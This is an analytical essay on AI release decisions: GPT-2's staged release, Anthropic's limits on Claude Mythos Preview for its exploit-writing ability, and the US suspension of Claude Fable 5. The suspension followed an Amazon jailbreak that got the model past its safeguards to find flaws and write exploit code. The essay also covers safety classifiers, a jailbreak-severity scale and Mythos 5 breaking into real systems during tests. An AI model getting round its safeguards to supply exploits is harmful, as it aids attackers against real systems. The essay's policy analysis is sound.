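When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, it cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", called its decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". The announcement does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", though people often attribute it to OpenAI and The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* still put it in quotation marks in 2026. According to The Next Web, OpenAI did not know the model to be dangerous but was not completely sure that it wasn't, and it worried more about text generators in general than about GPT-2. Headline writers presented a tentative precaution as a confident warning, much as officials had done with the estimates for swine flu and La Soufrière in 1976.

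In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions of GPT-2 one at a time and watching for misuse after each. Researchers measure a model's size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | It could imagine several kinds of misuse |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a similar model |
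| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | It had seen no strong evidence of misuse |

Outside partners tested some of the dangers OpenAI had imagined. In August OpenAI reported a Cornell University study in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked some of the samples, as a propagandist would. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and showed that it could produce propaganda for four ideologies.

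OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the text generated by the full GPT-2 model, but the company considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. If such a detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human-written articles, and one article in 100 was machine-written, about five of every six articles it flagged would be false alarms.

When OpenAI published the full model in November, it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

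By then, withholding the model offered little protection. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, described how two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling had rebuilt the full model using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The students published their version, arguing that large models were the best tools for spotting machine-written text. Connor Leahy built another, less convincing version, and admitted in *Addendum* that he had made "several rookie mistakes" in evaluating it.

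### The publicity charge and the rehearsal defence

Many language researchers were unimpressed from the start. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, summed up their complaint that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, joked that every new human could also generate fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. OpenAI gave critics some grounds for suspicion by briefing selected journalists in advance. One researcher complained that reporters had seen the large model's results while no researcher he knew of had.

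Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the decision in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), arguing that AI developers would one day need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that someone had to create them. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chip company Nvidia, thought the staged release did little good in this case because others could easily replicate the work, but that it might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had staged the release of its own model, praised the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

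The rehearsal with GPT-2 did little harm. It delayed the release of a model of limited ability by nine months and, as Cohen argued, may have slowed research on detecting machine-written text. It also produced measurements that nobody had in February. The press campaign wasn't needed for any of this, and it gave later critics an example to cite when they accused AI companies of raising false alarms.

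OpenAI eventually released GPT-2, so it is possible to check whether the feared harms followed, which can rarely be done when a danger is averted. The Decoder writes that they never materialised. Spam carries no record of which program wrote it, so some misuse may have gone unnoticed, but a large effect would have been hard to miss. The alarm about GPT-2 was probably false, but the underlying worry was better founded, since the evidence of harm from AI-generated media had become robust by 2026. Clark came to a similar view. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes him comparing such forecasts to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong. By 2024, anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

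### Why Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview

Clark, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, who all signed the GPT-2 announcement, later helped to found Anthropic. In spring 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at hacking. Its successor, Mythos 5, broke into real systems during tests that summer.

An attacker needs a vulnerability (a flaw in a piece of software) and an exploit (a working method of using that flaw). Anthropic claimed that the new model was much better than earlier ones at finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) announced that the company would not make the model generally available. Eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software would use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic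 offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

The company expected other developers to reach the same level soon and feared that some would not be careful about who used their models, so it wanted to give defenders a head start. It eventually aimed to let everyone use models of this class, once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try the safeguards first on a less capable model.

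Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described the evidence behind the decision in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They placed a program in a sealed environment, gave the model a short prompt asking it to find a vulnerability, and ran many copies in parallel, each starting from a different file. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. The team found thousands of flaws that it believed to be serious, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, allowed an attacker to crash a machine remotely. The thousand runs that uncovered it cost less than $20,000.

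The improvement in writing exploits was more striking. Anthropic's previous best model had turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Engineers with no formal security training also asked it to find flaws overnight and had a finished exploit when they woke up. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives this ability as one of the main reasons for the limited release.

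Outsiders could check very little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some claims hard to verify. To partly remedy this, they published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, for many of the unreleased documents. Readers could later use it to confirm that Anthropic had held the same document in April. Organisations that repaired their computers for the year 2000 seldom preserved evidence of the danger so carefully.

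### Tests by the UK institute and Epoch AI

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model itself and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. With only 10 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

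The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. The testers had also given the model access to the network and told it to attack. They concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended organisations once it had access to their networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment, although the version that Glasswing partners received completed it in 3 of 10 later attempts.

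The research group Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), dated 11 June, two months after the announcement. It combined about 15 tests, most of them measuring how well models write exploits, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. If the trend continued, an ordinary leading model would match it around November 2026, though possibly as early as July 2026 or as late as May 2027.

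Some sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on several tests, and that releasing GPT-5.5 had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI attributed the similar scores to some testers using an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and to some tests being so easy that both models scored close to the maximum. Mythos Preview was clearly ahead on newer tests. But GPT-5.5, its nearest rival, was about 3 months ahead of the trend, so Mythos Preview's lead over it was shorter than 7 months.

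The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was much less clear. Across 21 major organisations, the number of serious flaws entered in public records was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search had also risen sharply, partly because of Anthropic's free credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. Separating the effect of the model from that of the spending would require testing an old and a new model on the same code with equal budgets. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

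### The case that the danger was exaggerated

The sceptics' best-known example is curl, a widely used program for transferring data and one of the most heavily checked in the world. Mythos Preview reported five problems in it. According to Epoch AI, one was a low-severity vulnerability and the other four were false positives. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counts those four as three false positives and one ordinary bug. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that the model found problems better than earlier tools. In his *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), he writes that worthless AI-written reports gave way to "high quality chaos" around March 2026, before Anthropic announced the model.

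The result fits equally well with the new tool being excellent or unexceptional, because several AI tools had already searched curl and might have left little to find. It suggests that earlier tools were already good at finding flaws, but it provides almost no evidence about writing exploits.

AISLE, which sells a rival security system, gave small open models the code containing some of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Its *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reported that all eight models tested recognised a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one that cost only $0.11 per million tokens (the fragments of text by which developers charge). Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, was among those who cited the finding.

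Recognising a flaw in a selected piece of code is much easier than finding it among thousands of files. AISLE responded to this objection in *System Over Model* by reporting that small models had also detected the FreeBSD flaw while scanning without being told where to look. The results for the OpenBSD flaw were mixed. One open model reconstructed the whole attack, according to The Decoder, while another labelled the code "robust". Detection rates mean little without false-alarm rates, as with the safety tests that Kaur discussed.

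The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move". He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and criticized Anthropic for withholding its data and expecting people to trust it. His denial goes further than the evidence, since Epoch AI found only that the size of the improvement was unclear. It also leaves out Mythos's ability to write exploits, which was a main reason for the limited release and the area with the strongest evidence of a large advance.

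Cost and skill limit how many attacks people carry out, so a model that makes attacks cheaper or easier can increase their number even if it adds nothing new in kind. This answers another objection, suggested by LeCun's joke about GPT-2, that people could already write fake news before 2019 and skilled hackers could already write exploits before 2026. GPT-2 saved propagandists a little writing time, while Mythos Preview let people without security training obtain exploits that had previously required an expert.

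Schneier's complaint about the data was justified, and later figures strengthened it. In April, contractors checking 198 reports had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89% of the time. Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), gave results for 1,752 open-source flaws that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, found 90.6% of them genuine but only 62.4% high or critical. About five months into the project, Garrity, who works for a company that sells vulnerability information, compared ratings in Anthropic's public ledger. The model had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave 51.3% of them that rating. The samples differ, but they suggest that the flaws were mostly real and often less serious than the model had estimated.

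Garrity also doubted that so many were real, because the ledger listed more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones (202). But those 247 made up only 9% of the ledger, and more than 2,000 others had not yet been fixed. The final share of false alarms could be close to Anthropic's figure or well above it.

### General sale nine weeks later

On 9 June Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 used the same underlying model as the still-restricted Mythos 5 but passed risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Eighteen days earlier, Anthropic had written that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. A sceptic might conclude from the quick release that the danger had never been great, or that the company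 relaxed its standards when it had something to sell.

The sale was consistent with the goal Anthropic stated in April, which was general release with safeguards. Anthropic had been widening access gradually, and a week before the sale it added about 150 organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). At launch it deliberately made the safeguards too strict, accepting false alarms that would divert some legitimate scientific and security work. It expected to reduce these false alarms over time.

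A stronger version of the objection is that Anthropic itself decided the safeguards were ready. Outsiders helped test them, but Anthropic made the final judgment about a product that it sold for twice the price of its previous range. The US government challenged that judgment later in June by suspending Fable 5.

Defenders had also used less of their head start than the announcement implied. By 22 May, software makers had repaired 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects. Some partners moved faster, and Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. Finding flaws had become quick, but checking and repairing them still took people's time, and some volunteers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. If the new safeguards had failed in June, attackers would have found many of the known flaws unrepaired.

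A rough calculation shows how likely harm had to be to justify the April decision. Anthropic cites an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. If unrestricted release would have raised this by 1% over the nine weeks before the sale, and limiting access prevented all of the increase, the harm avoided would be about $860 million. With the $104 million in credits and donations as the only cost, limiting access was justified if the chance of that harm was above about 12%. Each additional $100 million in delayed benefits to ordinary customers would raise this threshold by about 12 percentage points. Nobody has published an estimate of those benefits, so a brief delay is easier to defend than a long one.

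### The attacks of late 2026

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not novel. It said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

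The rise supports the general forecast that capable AI would help attackers, which some people had dismissed as hype. It cannot show that withholding Mythos Preview was right, because the report does not attribute the attacks to that model or to flaws that only such a model could find. An attacker who enters through a weak password or an old, unrepaired flaw does not need an advanced model, and cheap open models were available regardless of what Anthropic did in April.

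The rise also does not show that the restriction failed. Attacks might have increased sooner or further if anyone could have used Mythos Preview without safeguards from April, and repairs made through Glasswing may have blocked some unrecorded attacks. The restriction may equally have made no difference. Other things also changed in the five months between the decision and the rise; for example, several companies released more capable models.

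Investigators could help answer the question by comparing the flaws used in the autumn attacks with the dated findings in Anthropic's ledger. If attackers often used flaws that Mythos Preview had found and nobody had yet repaired, that would suggest the danger was real and the head start too short. Attacks on organisations that had not installed Glasswing's repairs would be better evidence that the project protected those that had. Garrity's analysis provides a little evidence that attackers could have found some of the flaws independently. At least 18 had already been repaired when Anthropic reported them, so other people were finding some of the same flaws.

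## The US government's suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic voluntarily limited access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. In June, three days after Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, a Commerce Department order led the company to shut the model off for every user for more than 18 days. This was apparently the first time the US government had forced a leading AI model off the market.

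Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and news reports give the following sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Donald Trump issues an executive order on voluntary testing of new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive warns the Treasury secretary about a way round Fable 5's safeguards |
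| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic shuts them off for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

### An export control used as a recall

The executive order of 2 June gave officials no power to stop a release. According to Fortune (2026), it told agencies to set up a framework for companies to voluntarily give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release. It also created a clearinghouse for information on software vulnerabilities. The White House says the order rules out compulsory licensing of new models. Even so, sources told Fox Business that officials had described Fable 5 to Anthropic as the first test of the order (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered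 export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

Officials used export law to remove the model. They did not publish their letter to Anthropic, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) concludes that it most likely relied on a 2018 export control act. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for an activity that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department regularly sends such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but a letter covering every foreign national was unprecedented.

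The government also applies a "deemed export" rule, which treats giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. The order therefore covered many of Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and breaking the order could bring criminal and civil penalties, so it cut everyone off. The letter had arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, ran a script that tried the model every minute and logged the end of his access at 9:59 p.m.

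When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, realised that the letter would take the models offline, he rang Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The legal scholar Peter Swire also told Scientific American that the administration's real aim was to stop everyone, including Americans, from using the models. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, thought the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed these powers for AI systems that the public uses over the internet.

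### What the Amazon report showed

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon's researchers found one that led Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026) describes Jassy as one of several technology leaders who raised concerns that week.

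Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason not to exaggerate. But Jassy's warning was broader than the action it prompted. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that he told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, less capable models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

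Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and largely agreed. She told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the researchers had asked the questions defenders normally ask. In iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, she said she was apparently the only outside expert who had read the report.

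Officials described a much worse problem. According to Fox Business, they claimed that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If that were true, Haiku 4.5 could not have matched what Fable 5 did. Publishing Amazon's report would help a lot to show which description is right.

If Anthropic's description is right, the jailbreak was weak evidence of danger. The company had warned at launch that people would find narrow jailbreaks, which draw out a specific kind of restricted answer. The UK's AI Security Institute had developed a partial one within a few hours of testing, according to The Next Web's *US government orders Anthropic to kill Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Skilled testers would probably find a narrow jailbreak whether or not the safeguards protected the model's most dangerous abilities,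 so the likelihood ratio of such a finding is close to 1. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, would have been far stronger evidence, but testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding one.

Anthropic's comparison with other models shows that the particular answers in the report were of little use to attackers, but it does not show that the same technique would fail on harder tasks. One way to check is to try the technique on something only Mythos-class models can do, such as chaining several flaws into a complete attack. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no ability of this kind. The government ran its own tests, according to the official quoted by Axios, but has not published the results.

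### The government's reasons

Officials mainly objected to how Anthropic responded. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that the administration had acted "reluctantly" (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). A senior White House official told Politico, in remarks reprinted by the privacy association IAPP, that the government had turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate.

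A source at Anthropic gave Axios a different account, saying that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June, demanded that the company take both models down within 90 minutes and gave no details of the threat. Another source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything.

The two sides also disagree about the days before the release. Anthropic claims that the government explicitly approved the release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). An administration official complained in the same article that Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. The same would be true of any model's release, since no developer knows how to prevent jailbreaks completely.

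Officials had better grounds for refusing to take Anthropic's word that the weakness in its safeguards was minor, since the company had a product on sale and an upcoming stock market listing. A regulator should check such a judgment itself, but distrust of a company is a reason to test its model and doesn't make the model more dangerous.

A second concern was access by hostile states. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing the *Washington Post*, add that Anthropic's access list included a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been pushing for emergency controls before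 Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. A spokesperson said the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in the June talks.

An official gave a third reason in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the order. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government's security agencies had strengthened their own defences, which might take a few weeks. This is the best of the three arguments for a pause because it gives the pause a clear purpose and a rough end date. It also does not depend on how serious the jailbreak was.

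The order did not match the first two reasons well. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to suspend Mythos 5. The telecommunications company lost its access weeks before Mythos 5 was released, so it had presumably been using Mythos Preview, which the order did not suspend.

### Lost access and lasting uncertainty

Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", though users had had access for only three days. They could still use Claude Opus 4.8, which the error message recommended and which Willison was using for a programming task the next day. Nobody has published figures for lost revenue or how many customers moved to other companies. The direct loss from subscriptions may have been modest, because Anthropic had been offering Fable 5 to subscribers at no extra charge until 22 June.

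Security specialists feared that the suspension would hurt defenders most. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order. More than 40 people had signed it by 14 June, including executives from Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Two days later it had nearly 150 signatures, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories argued that the order had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", because other models could do what Amazon had shown.

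The number of signatures adds little to the technical case, since almost none of the signatories had read Amazon's report. The letter's two arguments also weaken each other, because if GPT-5.5 could do the same security work, defenders could switch to it and lose little. Fable 5 was stronger on harder problems, but its safeguards blocked much of that work, and according to the letter, security professionals had joked about those safeguards on launch day. The vetted partners who had just received Mythos 5 probably lost more. Some waited two weeks for its return, and others waited longer. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* reports that some signatories had warned about the dangers of Mythos in April, though that is consistent with thinking this jailbreak was minor.

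The order may also have made American models look unreliable to foreign customers. In *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (Axios, 2026), Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said that the administration's willingness to remove the best models "arbitrarily and abruptly" undermined its own programme to promote AI exports. The European Union began pressing for guaranteed access. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) expected companies to hesitate before releasing new models and foreign customers to gradually switch to models from their own countries. These predictions were made within days of the order, and the later popularity of Chinese models among American companies has other explanations, such as their low price.

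When the controls ended, the forecasting firm FutureSearch raised its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's value 90 days ahead from about $627 billion to about $720 billion, while its central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. These figures come from one forecaster's model and are not a measured loss. They suggest that the suspension mainly made a very bad outcome for the company more likely.

Some of the uncertainty lasted into October, when Anthropic's documents for investors warned that it could lose revenue and customers because of government actions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, quotes a further warning about "disproportionate regulatory action". Companies list almost any conceivable risk in such documents, but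 the government had already suspended one of Anthropic's models.

### The stricter safety classifier

To restore access to Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look harmful. Such systems miss some harmful requests and raise false alarms (false positives) about harmless ones.

Anthropic's classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, which the company calls a safety margin. Fable 5 launched with strict settings that gave it a wider margin than any earlier Anthropic model. With a wide margin, a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifier reaches requests that were unlikely to do harm anyway. Anthropic says Amazon's finding falls within this margin.

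The formula for the action threshold shows why a wide margin can make sense. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, though perhaps less well. Suppose this does 1 unit of harm if the request was harmless, and blocking a harmful request prevents 1,000 units. The classifier should then block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Among blocked requests just above that threshold, about 999 of every 1,000 would be harmless.

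The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, although Anthropic has not said by how much. A user whose code review goes to a weaker model may lose a few minutes or miss a bug, and programmers make such requests all day.

Anthropic's own test results cast doubt on whether the classifier improved security much. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities. For the behaviour in Amazon's report, the benefit of a correct block is therefore close to zero rather than 1,000. The classifier is worth its false positives only if the technique could also have led to something more dangerous.

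### Testing commitments and a scale for jailbreaks

When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give government testers expanded early access to models that advance national security capabilities, along with their safeguards, and to assign staff to work with the testers. It also promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, share the fixes for independent testing, and provide computing power for joint research. The company also set up round-the-clock monitoring of jailbreak reports and a programme through which outside researchers can submit them.

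Some of this predated the suspension. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, and they had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. The company says its list combines existing work with new proposals, so only part of it can be attributed to the suspension.

Most recently, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for judging how severe a jailbreak is. Until then, companies and governments had no agreed way to tell a trivial bypass from a dangerous one. The scale, as first proposed, has four parts. The last column below applies them to Amazon's finding, based on descriptions from Anthropic and Moussouris.

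| Part | Low score | High score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts | Low, since weaker models matched it |
| Breadth of capability gain | It works for a narrow set of attack tasks | It works for many different tasks | Probably low |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second try | Unclear, since finding a flaw is only part of an attack |
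| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is well known and available online | Probably high, since it resembled an ordinary request |

The first two parts describe what an attacker gains, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could cause harm. Anthropic's proposal did not specify how to combine the four. Adding the scores would be a mistake, because a useless but well-known trick could then outrank a powerful one that is hard to find. Capability gain should come first, since a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is harmless even if it is easy to use.

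With a shared scale on 12 June, both sides could have argued about the specific question of how much more the bypass let an attacker do than GPT-5.5 did. They would still have needed to trust whoever ran the tests and assigned the scores.

### GPT-5.6 and the missing standard

While Fable 5 was offline, the government asked OpenAI to delay its next model, GPT-5.6. On 26 June OpenAI began a limited preview, which it said the government had requested. Only about 20 organisations took part, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, and the administration approved them case by case. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) found no published criteria for approval. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the model, and OpenAI then set the public launch for 9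 July.

Delaying GPT-5.6 had real advantages over a recall. The public waited 13 days, less than for Fable 5, and nobody lost a tool they had already built into their work. The government had the model tested before it reached the public. But officials cited no particular flaw in GPT-5.6, so it is even harder to tell from outside whether the delay prevented anything.

It is also unclear how voluntary the delay was. In June an administration official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government. But in July a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an article on the lifting of the GPT-5.6 restrictions. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, but a competitor had just lost its best products in an afternoon.

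The government has not published a standard of evidence or a route of appeal for either case. Its letter to Anthropic did not specify the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to set out a transparent process based on technical facts. Just Security suggested that the Commerce Department could at least publish the nature of the threat, the steps that would resolve it and whether other models were likely to face the same treatment. Some of the details might help attackers, but a description as general as Anthropic's would not. Proposals for standing rules on pauses are meant to fill this gap.

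### A disproportionate response to an unproven danger

On the public evidence, the suspension was disproportionate. Whether the alarm was also false depends on test results the government has not released.

In the formula for the action threshold, the benefit of removing Fable 5 is limited to preventing harm that attackers could not have done with other models. If GPT-5.5 offered them the same help, that benefit was close to zero and the threshold was close to 1, so only near-certainty of danger could have justified the order. But if the bypass had given anyone with an account the full abilities of Mythos 5, the benefit could have been very large, because most of the serious flaws that Mythos Preview had found in open-source software were still unrepaired. A pause would then have been worthwhile even if danger was unlikely.

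Officials could not be sure on 12 June which of these was true. That uncertainty would have justified taking Fable 5 offline for a few days while CAISI repeated Amazon's tests on harder tasks. It did not justify including Mythos 5, and the government partly conceded this when it let some American organisations use that model again before Fable 5 returned. Officials could also have asked Anthropic to keep Fable 5 available but send every request involving software security to Opus 4.8. If Anthropic refused all changes, as Sacks alleges, this option was unavailable and the government's impatience is easier to understand.

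Later events do not show that the order was right. Mythos 5 entered real systems during tests that summer, but the problem there was how the model behaved when told to attack. The June order concerned people getting around Fable 5's safeguards.

Several facts would decide the matter:

- *The reach of the bypass.* Amazon's report and the government's own tests should show whether the technique unlocked anything beyond the abilities of GPT-5.5. The public accounts are hard to reconcile. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", while an official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had rejected the company's first fixes.
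- *The calls on 12 June.* Records would show whether officials asked for a repair or only for removal, what they told Anthropic about the threat, and how it answered.
- *Actual misuse.* Anthropic kept customers' data for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks. A search of the requests from 9 to 12 June could have shown whether anyone had used the technique for an attack.
- *Foreign access.* Evidence that a hostile state was about to obtain Mythos 5 would explain why the order covered that model.
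- *The use of the time.* If agencies repaired important systems while the models were offline, the suspension bought some protection even if the jailbreak was trivial.

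## What the cases share and how often alarms prove false

The table compares the ten decisions described so far. The evidence column reflects what people knew when they decided, and the last column reflects what is known now.

| Case | Signal | Strength of evidence at the time | Action | Could it be undone? | Cost | Verdict now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, 1976 | A new virus at one army base | Strong for spread on the base, weak for a pandemic | Vaccinating over 40 million people | Stockpiling yes, injections no | Over $100 million, and about 20 deaths from side effects | False alarm, disproportionate response |
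| Y2K | Two-digit years in software | Strong for large record systems, weak for chips in machinery | Worldwide inspection and repair | No | $200–500 billion | Partly averted danger, partly false alarm |
| La Soufrière, 1976 | Earthquakes, steam explosions and supposedly fresh glass | Moderate, and experts disagreed | Evacuating 73,600 people | Yes, but officials were slow to end it | About $342 million | Defensible but too long; danger disputed |
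| Long Valley, 1982 | Earthquakes and rising ground | Strong for unrest, weak for an eruption | Lowest grade of public notice | The notice yes, its effect on buyers less easily | Lower property investment, amount unknown | Accurate, but widely taken for a false alarm |
| Nevado del Ruiz, 1985 | A year of unrest and a hazard map | Strong for where mudflows would go, weak for when | No evacuation before the eruption | No | More than 23,000 deaths | Miss |
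| Flu pandemic, 2009 | A new virus in many countries | Strong for spread, weak for severity | Pandemic declaration and vaccine orders | The declaration yes, some orders no | Large vaccine surpluses | Real danger, disproportionate purchases in some countries |
| COVID-19, early 2020 | A new virus spreading between people | Strong by 30 January | Most governments waited | No | Larger outbreaks, extra deaths unknown | Miss |
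| GPT-2, 2019 | Convincing machine-written text | Weak | Release in stages over nine months | Yes | Some delayed research | Probably a false alarm, but a cheap one |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Thousands of software flaws and many working exploits | Strong for writing exploits, mixed for finding flaws | Access for selected organisations only | Yes | Up to $104 million, plus delayed benefits | Danger well supported, benefit unproven |
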